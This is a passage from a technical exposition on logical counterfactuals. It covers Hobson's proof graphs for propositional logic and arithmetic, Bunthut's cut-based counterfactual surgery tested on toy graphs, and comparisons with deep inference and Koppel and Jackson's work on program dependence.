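The proof graph has a node for every expression and an edge between two expressions if one application of a rule turns one into the other. For instance, Rule 2 puts an edge between (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬q and ¬q ∧ (p ∨ q). Edges have no direction because every rule works both ways. A proof of a theorem is a path from ⊤ to that theorem, and Hobson compares searching for a proof to finding a way through an infinite maze.

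For example, "α implies (β implies α)" is one of the three axioms in a common version of propositional logic. Written out, it is ¬α ∨ (¬β ∨ α), and this path leads to it:

| Step | Expression | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| | ⊤ | |
| 1 | ¬¬⊤ | 1 |
| 2 | ¬⊥ | 7 |
| 3 | ¬(⊥ ∧ β) | 9 |
| 4 | ¬(¬⊤ ∧ β) | 7 |
| 5 | ¬(¬(¬α ∨ α) ∧ β) | 6 |
| 6 | ¬((¬¬α ∧ ¬α) ∧ β) | 4 |
| 7 | ¬(¬¬α ∧ (¬α ∧ β)) | 3 |
| 8 | ¬(¬¬α ∧ (β ∧ ¬α)) | 2 |
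| 9 | ¬(¬¬α ∧ (¬¬β ∧ ¬α)) | 1 |
| 10 | ¬(¬¬α ∧ ¬(¬β ∨ α)) | 4 |
| 11 | ¬¬(¬α ∨ (¬β ∨ α)) | 4 |
| 12 | ¬α ∨ (¬β ∨ α) | 1 |

Steps 3 and 5 introduce β and α, which can be any expressions, so a single node can have infinitely many neighbours. For example, ⊤ has an edge to ¬α ∨ α for every α.

The other two axioms also follow from the rules, though Hobson states them without deriving them and suggests adding rules that equate them with ⊤ if they don't follow. The axiom (¬α → ¬β) → (β → α) is short for ¬(¬¬α ∨ ¬β) ∨ (¬β ∨ α). Rule 1 removes the double negation, and rules 1, 2 and 4 let us swap the two sides of the last "or". This gives ¬(α ∨ ¬β) ∨ (α ∨ ¬β), which rule 6 turns into ⊤. For the remaining axiom, (α → (β → γ)) → ((α → β) → (α → γ)), we can rewrite the second half to match the first and then apply rule 6 again.

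Two expressions of propositional logic are connected by a path exactly when they are equivalent. Every tautology is connected to ⊤. Every contradiction k is connected to ⊥, because ¬k is a tautology and so ⊥ ≡ ¬⊤ ≡ ¬¬k ≡ k. An expression such as p ∨ q, which can be true or false, is connected to neither.

The graph has many cycles. For example, we can start with p ∧ q, add two negations, swap p and q, remove the negations and swap back, which forms a cycle of four nodes. Hobson also describes an acyclic graph, in which the nodes are the symbols of a single expression and identical parts share a node. But that graph shows how an expression is built from its parts, so we can't use it to recompute what follows from a changed proposition.

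### Several premises in one node

Modus ponens now needs only one antecedent, α ∧ (α → β), which contains both of the usual premises. Writing out the conditional, we get:

| Step | Expression | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| | α ∧ (¬α ∨ β) | |
| 1 | (α ∧ ¬α) ∨ (α ∧ β) | 8 |
| 2 | (¬¬α ∧ ¬α) ∨ (α ∧ β) | 1 |
| 3 | ¬(¬α ∨ α) ∨ (α ∧ β) | 4 |
| 4 | ¬⊤ ∨ (α ∧ β) | 6 |
| 5 | ¬¬(¬⊤ ∨ (α ∧ β)) | 1 |
| 6 | ¬(¬¬⊤ ∧ ¬(α ∧ β)) | 4 |
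| 7 | ¬(⊤ ∧ ¬(α ∧ β)) | 1 |
| 8 | ¬(¬(α ∧ β) ∧ ⊤) | 2 |
| 9 | ¬¬(α ∧ β) | 5 |
| 10 | α ∧ β | 1 |

Suppose α is f(17) = 2 and β is "g returns 12". One node contains both f(17) = 2 and the conditional that g returns 12 if f(17) = 2, and a path leads from it to "f(17) = 2 and g returns 12". The calculation 17 − 5 − 5 − 5 gives another proof that g returns 12, and the premises of that proof share a different node. The graph therefore distinguishes two premises that are needed together from two that would each be enough alone. (Letting one edge join more than two nodes would also do this.)

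But the path ends at α ∧ β, and we wanted β. In general α ∧ β is not equivalent to β, so no rule can simply discard α. Hobson's solution is to keep every line of the proof until the end, then turn the ones we no longer need back into ⊤:

1. Begin with ⊤, and keep all the lines proved so far in one long "and".
2. To add an axiom, attach another ⊤ by rule 5 and rewrite it as the axiom.
3. To apply modus ponens to two earlier lines α and α → β, copy the conditional by rule 10, and use rules 2 and 3 to move the copy next to α. Rewrite α ∧ (α → β) as α ∧ β, and move β to the end.
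4. When the theorem appears, copy it by rule 10. Then reverse all the earlier steps on the original lines, which turns them back into ⊤, and remove this ⊤ by rules 2 and 5.

For example, suppose A and A → B are both axioms. The main stages of the proof of B are:

| Expression | What happened |
|---|---|
| ⊤ | start |
| A | first axiom |
| A ∧ (A → B) | second axiom |
| A ∧ (A → B) ∧ (A → B) | copied the conditional |
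| A ∧ B ∧ (A → B) | modus ponens |
| A ∧ (A → B) ∧ B | moved B to the end |
| (A ∧ (A → B) ∧ B) ∧ B | copied B |
| ⊤ ∧ B | reversed the earlier steps |
| B | removed ⊤ |

This works for any ordinary proof in propositional logic, so there is a path from ⊤ to every tautology. The path is more than twice as long as it would be if we could drop the unwanted lines.

We can remove A at the end only because A is an axiom, and therefore connected to ⊤. If s follows from assumptions p, q and r that we haven't proved, there is a path from p ∧ q ∧ r to p ∧ q ∧ r ∧ s, but we can't remove the assumptions. This suits a supposition such as f(17) = 1, which stays in the conjunction alongside everything we infer from it.

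### From propositions to arithmetic

The second post extends the system to theories about numbers. Each symbol gets a type for its output and for each of its inputs. The sign <, for example, takes two numbers and gives a truth value, so 3 < 7 can occur anywhere that p can. If Sα is the number after α, we can add rules such as:

Sα < Sβ ≡ α < β

α < 0 ≡ ⊥

0 < Sα ≡ ⊤

To prove that 1 < 3, we write it as S0 < SSS0. The first of these rules turns it into 0 < SS0, and the last turns that into ⊤.

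A logic also needs a way to substitute numbers for variables. Substitution is usually an instruction in the description of a rule, but Hobson makes it a symbol with its own rules. Sub(X, 5, 3 + X) means "3 + X with 5 in place of X". One rule splits it into Sub(X, 5, 3) + Sub(X, 5, X), and others reduce the two parts to 3 and 5. Rules for addition can then reduce 3 + 5 to 8.

For statements about all numbers, there is a rule that "for all X, ⊤" is equivalent to ⊤. Since 0 < SX is also equivalent to ⊤, we can prove that the successor of every number is greater than 0:

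⊤ ≡ for all X, ⊤ ≡ for all X, 0 < SX

Hobson adds four axioms about equality and "for all", making each equivalent to ⊤. The post says only that Hobson believes these rules, or something like them, are enough for predicate logic, and that further rules could produce any first-order theory (a theory written in predicate logic). The listed rules aren't enough for every such theory. For instance, they don't include induction, which Peano arithmetic needs.

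The post outlines a proof of a more general theorem. Suppose that a program can list all the pairs of expressions we want to count as equivalent, and that replacing part of an expression with an equivalent part always gives an equivalent expression. Then some finite set of extra symbols and rules makes all these pairs equivalent in the graph.

The rules are designed to run the program. Some of them encode expressions as strings of 0s and 1s. To keep consecutive strings separate, the code for each string consists of as many 0s as the string has digits, then a 1, then the string in reverse. The string 10 becomes 00101, where the two 0s before the first 1 mean that two digits follow it. Other rules imitate the steps of a Turing machine. Under one such rule, a machine in state 1 that reads a blank writes a 1, moves right and enters state 3.

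To connect an expression α to an equivalent expression β, we attach the code for β to the code for α and run the machine on both. If the machine finds the pair on its list, the rules add a symbol for success, run the computation backwards and decode β. Hobson concludes that we can build a graph of this kind from any proof system whose proofs a computer can check.

The theorem is that the wanted equivalences hold, but a useful graph must also have no unwanted ones, and this outline doesn't rule them out. The rules can produce them because they also work backwards. Suppose the machine fails on two unrelated inputs and erases its tape both times. Both runs end in the same expression, so following one run forwards and the other backwards connects two unrelated expressions in the graph. If one is true and the other false, ⊤ is then connected to ⊥. A machine that keeps a record of its steps would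 avoid this particular problem, but the outline doesn't require one. Hobson acknowledges that the proofs are not fully formalised.

### When two systems are the same

Proof lengths depend on the choice of rules, so the third post defines when two systems are essentially the same, using two small theories of the integers as an example.

The first theory has the constant 0, a symbol a for adding 1 and a symbol b for subtracting 1. It has two rules:

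a(b(α)) ≡ α

b(a(α)) ≡ α

An expression's value is its number of a's minus its number of b's. Each integer has its own connected part of the graph, so a(a(a(b(b(0))))) and b(a(a(0))) are connected, since both have the value 1.

The second theory also has 0, but its other symbols are F, G and H. (Hobson writes them in lower case, and the capitals here distinguish them from the programs f, g and h.) F adds 2, G subtracts 3 and H adds 5. Leaving out the brackets, its rules are:

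FFFGGα ≡ α

Fα ≡ HGα

FHα ≡ HFα

GHα ≡ HGα

Each rule preserves the value. In the first, 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 − 3 = 0, and in the second, 2 = 5 − 3. This graph again has one connected part for each integer.

To compare the theories, we translate each symbol of one into a fixed combination of symbols of the other:

| First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|
| a becomes FFG (2 + 2 − 3 = 1) | F becomes aa |
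| b becomes FG (2 − 3 = −1) | G becomes bbb |
| | H becomes aaaaa |

A theory S is at least as weak as a theory T if there is a translation from S to T such that two expressions are connected in S exactly when their translations are connected in T. The theories are equivalent if each is at least as weak as the other.

There are infinitely many pairs of expressions, so we can't check them one by one, but Hobson proves that checking two conditions is enough. First, translating an expression there and back must give something connected to the original. For example, a becomes FFG and then aaaabbb, which reduces to a. Second, the two sides of every rule must still be connected after translation. A path then translates into a path, because each of its steps does. Conversely, if the translations of two expressions are connected, we can translate that path back. Its ends are connected to the original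 expressions, so the originals are connected to each other.

The rule that a(b(0)) equals 0 shows how the second condition works. The translation of a(b(0)) is FFGFG0, and four steps reduce it to 0:

FFGFG0 ≡ FFGHGG0 ≡ FFHGGG0 ≡ FFFGG0 ≡ 0

The two theories are equivalent, but a fact that takes one step to prove in the first takes four steps in this proof from the second. If we added FFGFGα ≡ α to the second theory as a fifth rule, the fact would take one step to prove there too, and the expanded theory would still be equivalent to the original two.

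Hobson therefore suggests considering all the theories equivalent to a given one, giving simpler theories more weight, instead of measuring proofs in just one. This would make the result less dependent on any single choice of rules. But we can add any theorem as a rule without changing which expressions are connected, so for every theorem there is an equivalent theory that proves it in one step. The result depends on how quickly the weights fall as theories become more complicated, and Hobson doesn't specify a measure of simplicity.

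### Equational logic and deep inference

Logicians had built systems with similar features long before 2019. Equational logic, which computer scientists sometimes teach as a practical way to write proofs, is based on replacing equals with equals. It has four rules, all of which have a counterpart in Hobson's graph:

| Rule of equational logic | In the proof graph |
|---|---|
| Substitution: put any expression in place of a variable in a theorem | choose expressions for α, β and γ |
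| Leibniz: if P = Q, replacing P with Q in a larger expression gives an equal expression | rewrite part of an expression |
| Transitivity: from P = Q and Q = R, infer P = R | follow two edges in a row |
| Equanimity: from P and P ≡ Q, infer Q | start from ⊤ |

Transitivity and equanimity each have two premises, but the graph doesn't need separate rules for them because following a path from ⊤ already applies both.

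By Birkhoff's theorem in equational logic, an equation follows from a set of equations exactly when we can derive it by such replacements. So in a theory made only of equations, like the two theories of the integers, searching for paths finds everything that follows from the rules.

Deep inference, a newer branch of proof theory, is even closer to Hobson's system. Its rules can also rewrite any part of a formula, and *A System of Interaction and Structure II* explains that there is basically no need for rules with more than one premise. Proofs are therefore sequences of formulas instead of trees. In *Locality for Classical Logic*, Brünnler defines a proof as such a sequence starting from "true", just as Hobson's paths start from ⊤.

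Deep inference differs mainly in also having one-way rules. One of them, called switch, turns A ∧ (B ∨ C) into (A ∧ B) ∨ C. If A is false and C is true, the first formula is false and the second is true, so the reverse step would be invalid. Hobson avoids one-way rules because they are unsafe inside a negation. Brünnler allows negation only on the smallest parts of a formula, so a rule is never applied inside a negated expression.

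Bruscoli and Guglielmi (2007), in *On the Proof Complexity of Deep Inference*, translate ordinary proofs in almost the same way as Hobson. They keep all the lines in one long conjunction, copy the two premises of modus ponens, and put the copies next to each other. The switch rule then turns A ∧ (¬A ∨ B) into (A ∧ ¬A) ∨ B, and another rule replaces A ∧ ¬A with ⊥, leaving B. At the end, a one-way rule that turns any formula into ⊤ removes the unwanted lines, so they don't need to reverse the whole proof. They calculate that the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the original proof, and that the total number of symbols grows at most with the square of its size, because every line repeats all the earlier ones.

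Brünnler was interested in how much work a computer must do at each step, which Hobson's rules don't reflect. Rule 10 copies an expression of any size in one step, but a computer that stores the expression across several processors would have to inspect all of it. Brünnler's system for propositional logic replaces such rules with ones that copy only the smallest parts, so each step needs a limited amount of work. Counting steps would therefore measure different things in the two systems.

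Proof theory also partly answers the worry about choosing a system. Frege systems are the ordinary propositional systems with axioms and rules such as modus ponens. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved that a proof in one Frege system can be translated into any other in the same language with at most a polynomial increase in size. Bruscoli and Guglielmi use this theorem and prove the same bound for translations between Frege systems and deep inference.

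For example, suppose translating a proof between two systems at most squares its length, in either direction. If the shortest proofs of two theorems have 1,000 and 1,000,000 symbols in one system, the first theorem could need as many as 1,000,000 in the other and the second as few as 1,000, which would reverse their order. But if the second theorem's shortest proof had 10³⁰⁰ symbols, its shortest proof in the other system would still have at least 10¹⁵⁰, far more than the first's. A definition of counterfactuals that relied only on enormous differences would give the same answers in many systems, but Garrabrant's provisional "half as long" would not.

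Even enormous differences in proof length can disappear when the proof system changes. Bruscoli and Guglielmi discuss a series of tautologies whose proofs grow exponentially in Gentzen systems that don't allow intermediate lemmas. In a similarly restricted form of deep inference, the proofs grow only with the square of the tautology's size, because the rules can work from the inside of the formula outwards. These results also concern propositional logic, while most of the suppositions in decision theory need arithmetic.

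### Paths from a false proposition

Hobson's three posts give a graph and a way to compare theories, but they do not define a counterfactual. In the last one, Hobson hopes that weighting theories by simplicity will lead to logical counterfactuals that allow degrees of truth.

Connection alone can't provide the definition. Suppose the graph correctly represents Peano arithmetic. Then f(17) = 1, "g returns 11" and "g returns 900" are all connected to ⊥ because they are false, so f(17) = 1 is connected to both statements about g.

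The lengths of the paths may still differ. To get from f(17) = 1 to "f(17) = 1 and g returns 11", we add the definition of g, replace f(17) with 1 and add 10. For 900, we can go through ⊥. If it takes r steps to turn f(17) = 1 into ⊥, we can do the following:

1. Turn f(17) = 1 into ⊥, in r steps.
2. Turn ⊥ into "⊥ and g returns 900" by rule 9, in one step.
3. Reverse the first r steps inside this expression, which gives "f(17) = 1 and g returns 900".

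In this graph, explosion is a detour of 2r + 1 steps. As with Garrabrant's conjecture, the comparison clearly favours 11 only when the supposition is hard to refute, but f(17) = 1 is easy to refute.

A definition that chose the nearest consequence would also have the problem described in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The short proof there from the agent's action to a payoff of 0 would become a short path in the graph. Weighting equivalent theories doesn't obviously help, because the axiom that made 10 easy to prove was the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove. Bunthut's *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* uses Hobson's rules to remove part of the graph instead of measuring paths through all of it.

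## Counterfactual surgery on a proof graph

Bunthut's *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* (8 August 2020) applies something like causal surgery to Hobson's graph, where every expression is a node and a proof is a path from ⊤. Bunthut aims to cut enough of the graph that no path gets around the proposition we change. Bunthut says the definition is not workable as it stands, but hopes it can stop a reasoner from "outthinking the counterfactual" by calculating long enough to refute its own supposition.

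The post contains no worked example. This section tests the definition on small illustrative graphs, and most of the difficulties they reveal do not appear in the post.

### A graph with three propositions

Let q be "f(17) = 2", let s be "17 − 5 − 5 − 5 = 2", and let r be "g returns 12", which we can prove from either of them. A toy theory of these propositions needs only four rules:

q ≡ ⊤

s ≡ ⊤

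r ≡ q

r ≡ s

We also keep Hobson's rule that ⊥ is equivalent to ¬⊤ and leave out his other rules for now. As before, a rule can rewrite part of an expression, so r ≡ q also turns ¬q into ¬r.

There are two direct proofs of r. One is the path ⊤, q, r, and the other is ⊤, s, r.

Suppose we change only q, by deleting the rule q ≡ ⊤ and adding ¬q ≡ ⊤. The path through s still proves r, and the rule r ≡ q then gives us q again, so q is both true and false. This is the re-derivation problem again. Bunthut therefore changes a whole set of propositions at once.

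### The cut and the assignment

The definition has five ingredients. (Bunthut calls the last one f, and the capital F here distinguishes it from the program f.)

| | Meaning | In the toy graph |
|---|---|---|
| e | the target, a proposition whose truth may change | r |
| C | a cut, meaning a set that every proof of e must pass through | q and s |
| B | every proposition with a proof that avoids C | ⊤ |
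| G | the members of C and their negations | q, s, ¬q and ¬s |
| F | an assignment that either keeps or negates each member of C | four possibilities |

C must also be minimal, so that removing any of its members would leave some proof of e unblocked. C must not contain e, because otherwise we could answer the question by changing e itself.

The members of B are analogous to the variables upstream of a causal intervention. We can reach them from ⊤ without touching the cut, so they should keep their truth values.

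Let F(C) be the set of propositions we get by applying F to every member of C. We then modify the graph in two ways:

1. Wherever a single step leads from a member of B to a member of G, forbid the use of that rule with those values for its letters.
2. For every proposition y in F(C), add the rule y ≡ ⊤.

Suppose the modified graph has no path from ⊤ to ⊥. If it has a path from ⊤ to e, then "if F(C), then e" is true. If it has a path from ⊤ to ¬e, then "if F(C), then not e" is true. Bunthut states the condition about ⊥ only for e, but it is needed for ¬e too, because a contradictory system proves both.

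In the toy graph, the steps from B to G are the ones from ⊤ to q and from ⊤ to s. The definition therefore forbids the rules q ≡ ⊤ and s ≡ ⊤, then adds two new rules according to F:

| F(C) | A path from ⊤ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| q and s | ⊤, q, r | r |
| ¬q and ¬s | ⊤, ¬q, ¬r | not r |
| ¬q and s | ⊤, ¬q, ¬r, ¬s, ¬⊤, ⊥ | none |
| q and ¬s | ⊤, ¬s, ¬r, ¬q, ¬⊤, ⊥ | none |

The first row changes nothing, and r is still true. In the second row, f(17) is not 2 and the subtractions don't give 2 either, so g doesn't return 12. This row contains no contradiction. If q, s and r are all false, every remaining rule connects two expressions with the same truth value, so no path leads from ⊤ to ⊥.

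In the third row, we try to change q alone. We keep s by adding back the rule s ≡ ⊤, and the path to ⊥ uses this rule in its second-to-last step to turn ¬s into ¬⊤. The definition gives no answer here, which is better than the explosion we would get from adding f(17) = 1 to Peano arithmetic. But we might still want an answer, since it seems reasonable to ask what g would return if only f(17) were different.

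### Why the definition forbids rules and not just edges

Deleting only the edges from ⊤ to q and from ⊤ to s is not enough, because the rules that produce them, q ≡ ⊤ and s ≡ ⊤, can also rewrite q and s inside longer expressions. Once we add ¬q ≡ ⊤, there is a path ⊤, ¬q, ¬⊤, ⊥, whose second step replaces the q inside ¬q with ⊤. So even the second row of the table would become contradictory.

The definition also shouldn't forbid a general law of logic just because one step across the cut uses it. Bunthut gives the example of ((a → b) ∧ (a → b)) ∨ c, which Hobson's rule α ∧ α ≡ α turns into (a → b) ∨ c. In this step, the rule's parameter α has the value "a → b". If the step leads from B to G, we may no longer use the rule for that value of α in any expression, but we may still use it for every other value.

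This is more selective than removing axioms. If the step that gives f(17) its value uses a general rule of arithmetic, we lose the rule only for the numbers or expressions in that step. If we choose the cut well, we could keep 1 + 10 = 11.

Forbidding the rule also protects what lies upstream. Take a chain of three propositions, with the rules x ≡ ⊤, y ≡ x and z ≡ y, and let z be the target. We choose y as the only member of C, so B contains ⊤ and x. The step from B to G is the one from x to y, so we lose the rule y ≡ x. After we add ¬y ≡ ⊤, there is a path ⊤, ¬y, ¬z, and x still has its old proof:

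| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surgery | true | true | true |
| After negating y | true | false | false |

Causal surgery on a chain of arrows from x to y to z would give the same result. If we had deleted only the edge between x and y, we would have used the rule y ≡ x to derive ¬x from ¬y, and then derived ¬⊤ and ⊥.

The chain shows an advantage of surgery over proof length. Eisenstat's counterexamples relied on a short proof that led from an agent's action back to the search that caused it. Let x be the statement of what the search found, y the statement of what the agent did, and z the statement of its payoff. Provable implication lets us reason from y back to x, whereas surgery on y blocks that step and keeps the step from y to z. Nobody has carried this out for Eisenstat's programs, where the proofs are much more complicated than a chain, but surgery could at least prevent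 the kind of reasoning that went wrong there.

### Adding the rest of Hobson's rules

The toy graph works only because it has so few expressions. With all ten of Hobson's rules, q and s no longer form a cut. Here is a proof of r that visits neither:

| Expression | Rule |
|---|---|
| ⊤ | |
| ⊤ ∧ ⊤ | α ∧ ⊤ ≡ α |
| q ∧ ⊤ | q ≡ ⊤ |
| r ∧ ⊤ | r ≡ q |
| r | α ∧ ⊤ ≡ α |

The proof passes through q ∧ ⊤, which is equivalent to q but is a different node. If we added q ∧ ⊤ to C, a proof could still go through (q ∧ ⊤) ∧ ⊤, ¬¬q, or q ∧ q. For every number n, there is a proof that builds a conjunction of n copies of ⊤, turns one copy into q, turns that q into r, and then removes the remaining copies. Only one expression in this proof contains q or s but not r, so a cut made only of such expressions must contain infinitely many of them.

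One objection to surgery on logic was that changing a single proposition would spread to arbitrarily many nodes. Here the change covers infinitely many nodes before we work out any consequences. A short description can pick out an infinite set, so this doesn't rule out surgery by itself. Minimal cuts also exist in an infinite graph. Since every proof is finite, we can start from any cut, go through its members one at a time, and drop each one if the remaining members still form a cut.

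However, F now involves infinitely many choices, which must be consistent with each other. Keeping q while negating q ∧ ⊤ will usually lead to a contradiction. We might require F to treat two expressions alike if the ten rules of logic prove them equivalent without any axioms. That would cover q and q ∧ ⊤, but not f(17) = 2 and f(17) + 1 = 3, which are equivalent only by arithmetic. If we also allow all of arithmetic in proving equivalence, every theorem is equivalent to every other, and negating one would negate them all.

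The definition of G also needs repair. Bunthut defines G as the set of propositions that are in C or whose negation is in C. We want ¬q to be in G when q is in C, but the negation of ¬q is ¬¬q, which is not the same expression as q. Under the literal definition, G contains no negations in the toy graph, so F can't change anything. We can either treat an expression and its double negation as one proposition, as in the table above, or make sure C contains ¬¬q whenever it contains q.

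### Cuts that tell us nothing

Every proof begins at ⊤, so the set containing only ⊤ is a minimal cut for any target except ⊤ itself. No proof avoids it, so B is empty and the definition forbids no rules. If F keeps ⊤, nothing changes. If F negates it, we add the rule ¬⊤ ≡ ⊤ and get a contradiction immediately. With this cut, the definition can therefore only give what is actually true or no answer.

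Sometimes {⊤} is the only cut that doesn't contain e. If e is an axiom with its own rule e ≡ ⊤, one proof of e consists of just ⊤ and e. A cut that doesn't contain e must then contain ⊤, and because cuts are minimal, it contains nothing else. So the definition can't describe how an axiom would have turned out differently.

The same problem arises with theorems. Adding r ≡ ⊤ to the toy theory doesn't change what it proves, but {q, s} is no longer a cut, so the counterfactual about g disappears. Proof length also depended on the choice of rules, since an extra rule could shorten a proof, but under this definition an extra rule can remove a counterfactual altogether.

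We could also cut at the other end of the graph, just before the target. With Hobson's ten rules and the four toy rules, r has exactly five neighbours: q, s, ¬¬r, r ∧ ⊤ and r ∧ r. Together they form a minimal cut. Three of them restate r, so negating them comes close to assuming the answer.

This cut also reveals a more serious fault. Suppose F keeps all five neighbours, so that nothing is supposed to change and r should still be true. B contains ¬¬q, which we can reach from ⊤ by way of ¬¬⊤. The rule r ≡ q leads from ¬¬q to ¬¬r, which is in C, so the definition forbids r ≡ q everywhere. The same thing happens to every other step into r:

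| Step into r | Step from B into C that uses the same rule and values |
|---|---|
| from q | from ¬¬q to ¬¬r |
| from s | from ¬¬s to ¬¬r |
| from ¬¬r | from ¬¬¬¬r to ¬¬r |
| from r ∧ ⊤ | from ¬¬(r ∧ ⊤) to ¬¬r |
| from r ∧ r | from ¬¬(r ∧ r) to ¬¬r |

No path leads to r any more, even though we have not changed any member of the cut. A definition of counterfactuals should at least imply that r would be true if things were as they are.

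Because the same rule can act inside a longer expression, deleting edges removes too little, and forbidding the rule everywhere can remove too much. A better version would have to forbid some uses of a rule while allowing others with the same values, but Bunthut's definition provides no way to distinguish them.

### Equivalence has no direction

In the causal version of the toy graph, r would have an equation such as r = q or s. Setting q to 0 and leaving s at 1 gives r = 1, just as the prisoner in the firing-squad example dies even if Bob doesn't fire. This question has no answer in the proof graph, because its edges work in both directions. The path from s to r continues to q, which contradicts the supposition that q is false.

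The cut restores direction only where it crosses the graph. In the chain, it separated x from y, so we couldn't reason back from y to x. In the toy graph, it separates ⊤ from q and s, so we can still reason forward from s to r and then back to q.

The trouble arises partly because the toy rules make r equivalent to q instead of merely implied by it. We could express a one-way connection by replacing r ≡ q with (¬q ∨ r) ≡ ⊤, and treating s likewise. Then q can be false while s and r are true, so keeping s no longer forces a contradiction. But a proof of r now goes through conjunctions such as q ∧ (¬q ∨ r), so the cut has to include these conjunctions or something else on the same paths.

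Conjunctions add another ambiguity, because negating one doesn't specify which conjunct is false. Negating q ∧ (¬q ∨ r) means that q is false or that q doesn't imply r. If q is "f(17) = 2" and ¬q ∨ r comes from the code of g, we don't know whether to change the value of f or the program that uses it. Hobson's system joins premises so that each inference has only one antecedent, but a counterfactual usually has to change one premise and keep the others.

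Even with one-way rules, arithmetic alone doesn't give the graph an overall direction. Peano arithmetic proves any two of its theorems equivalent, so a path leads from each theorem to every other. The cut therefore has to block paths in both directions.

### Several premises at once

Darmani, a commenter on the post, thought Bunthut was stuck on superficial features of the formalism. Darmani's profile on another site lists James Koppel's home page and an MIT doctorate in programming languages. Darmani saw no need to give every rule a single antecedent and suggested two alternatives. One is to use a hypergraph, whose edges can each join more than two nodes, so that modus ponens becomes one edge from A and "if A then B" to B. The other is to join the premises into one proposition, as in proof categories, where a proof leads from one formula to another.

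Joining the premises is close to what Hobson's rules already do, since they apply modus ponens to the single node A ∧ (A → B). Using a hypergraph is a bigger change because proofs branch like trees instead of forming paths, but we can still define a cut as a set that meets every proof of e.

Bunthut replied that representing several premises wasn't difficult, since two kinds of node would do it. The restriction to one antecedent makes the cut easier to reason about, because every inference to a point beyond C then comes from something that has passed through C. With several premises, an inference could combine a premise derived from the supposition with one from B, and Bunthut wasn't sure that the two sides of the cut would stay separate.

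The worry is reasonable, because combining f(17) = 1 with the definition of f would produce a contradiction. But a useful counterfactual has to allow some mixed inferences, such as combining f(17) = 1 with the code of g.

Single-antecedent rules don't prevent mixing either. From f(17) = 1 we can derive "f(17) = 1 and ⊤", then replace ⊤ with any member of B whose proof is still allowed. The two premises now share a node, so the next rule can use both. This difficulty is easier to see in the hypergraph, because in Hobson's graph it is inside the conjunctions. In either representation, we still need to know which facts from B may combine with the supposition.

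Darmani had also recommended an earlier paper by computer scientists on counterfactuals about programs. Bunthut objected that its treatment of belief relies on models, structures in which all of a system's statements are true. Having a model is a property of the whole system, whereas surgery is meant to break a few things without destroying the rest. The requirement that the modified graph not prove ⊥ has the same drawback, since a path to ⊥ might use any of the remaining rules.

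That requirement is also hard to check. If C contains only ⊤ and F keeps it, the modified graph is the same as the original. For Peano arithmetic, the requirement is then that Peano arithmetic be consistent, which the theory can't prove. Other cuts forbid some rules, so their consistency may be easier to prove, but a program that only searches for a path to ⊥ will never finish if there isn't one.

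### Dependence between parts of a program

Darmani told Bunthut that a draft paper on counterfactuals for programming languages had run into similar problems and used hypergraphs. The published work took a different approach. In a comment on Newcomb's problem, Darmani refers to the "superspecs" of an earlier paper for the programming conference Onward! (*All of Darmani's Comments + Replies*). The idea comes from *Demystifying Dependence* (Koppel and Jackson, 2020), which appeared three months after Bunthut's post and asks what it means for one part of a program to depend on another.

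Their answer adapts theories of causation. A part of a program matters to a property if changing that part, perhaps together with others, could have changed the property. The paper represents a program as a state machine, which has a set of states and at most one next step from each. An intervention replaces one of these steps, and the program continues from there.

A state machine has much more structure than a proof graph. It runs in one direction and each state has only one successor, so there is only one path to recompute. Koppel and Jackson found that proofs fit this framework poorly, because a proof search can branch in many ways. To analyse proofs that a program meets its specification, they had to make the search deterministic by requiring programmers to write down the facts that each loop preserves and by letting a proof discard information only at marked places. They also mention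 preliminary work on tree-shaped proofs, which they considered more suitable.

Sets of changes matter here too. Suppose an app uses one payment service and switches to a backup if that service fails. Breaking the main service alone doesn't stop the payment, so on the simplest definition of a cause, the payment doesn't depend on it. Breaking both does stop it, so the payment depends on the pair. The main service and the backup correspond to q and s in the toy graph, and the successful payment corresponds to r. The app still works with only one service broken, whereas the proof graph runs into a contradiction.

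In another example, a robot moves according to the majority vote of five programs that always agree. Changing one or two of them has no effect, but changing any three can alter the robot's movement. There are ten groups of three, and the example gives no reason to prefer one. A proof graph may likewise have many minimal cuts for the same target.

The comparison is most useful for showing which changes to allow. Suppose a program crashes when a string is longer than 1,000 characters, and we want to know whether the length caused the crash. If the program stores the length in a separate field, we could set that field to 1,001 and leave the text alone. The program would probably crash, but only because the field no longer matches the text. Supposing that f(17) = 1 while keeping the whole definition of f is a similar mistake.

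Koppel and Jackson therefore require a "super-specification", which defines what changes count as reasonable. In one of their examples, the first of two modules sets a variable called choice to 1 but guarantees only that it will be 1, 2 or 3. The second module doubles it and guarantees that the result will be less than 10. If we may replace the first module with any code that meets its guarantee, the result is at most 6, so the second module's guarantee doesn't depend on how the first one works. If we may also change the first module's guarantee, choice could be 5 and the result 10, so the second module's guarantee does depend on the first module.

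The same code gives both answers, depending on which changes are permitted. Koppel and Jackson argue that a program's text generally does not contain enough information to determine what depends on what, because this also depends on the programmer's intentions. They consider any definition that does not use such information flawed. If they are right about programs, a proof graph alone is unlikely to determine C and F.

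In the comment on Newcomb's problem, Darmani suggests a restriction of this kind. The agent's choice and the predictor's model of it may occupy different nodes, but no permitted change can give them different values. This would produce the right dependence, but the restriction doesn't help anyone recognise that both nodes stand for the same decision. Someone has to know that already in order to impose it.

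### Stopping a logical inductor early

Bunthut offers some indirect support for the cut. A logical inductor run for only a short time often gives sensible answers to logical counterfactuals, and the graph might explain why. If a supposition is closer to the consequence than the axioms are, the inductor will probably find the path from the supposition first. It gives the right answer until it finds the separate proof from the axioms. The cut would remove that proof, so further calculation could no longer spoil the answer.

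For example, suppose f divided by 7 instead of 5, and its input n had a million digits with no special pattern. An inductor could infer "g returns 11" from f(n) = 1 in a few steps, long before it finished the division. A graph with the division cut off would give the same answer.

This is a plausible account of easy cases like g, though Bunthut presents it only as something the method could explain if it worked. It doesn't cover h, because an inductor may work out what h returns before it learns that f and h always agree. In that case the axioms are closer to the consequence than the supposition is.

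Stopping early also doesn't help when a short path goes backwards, as in Eisenstat's counterexamples, but a cut could block such a path. A cut can block paths of any length, so it could also remove a proof that no inductor would find for centuries.

A reasoner who uses the cut still has to think ahead. Checking that one particular proof of e passes through C is easy, but to know that C is a cut, we have to know that every proof does. A program can look for a proof that avoids C, but if there is none, the search through an infinite graph won't end. An inductor that stops early doesn't need to know that every proof passes through C.

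### Which cut to use

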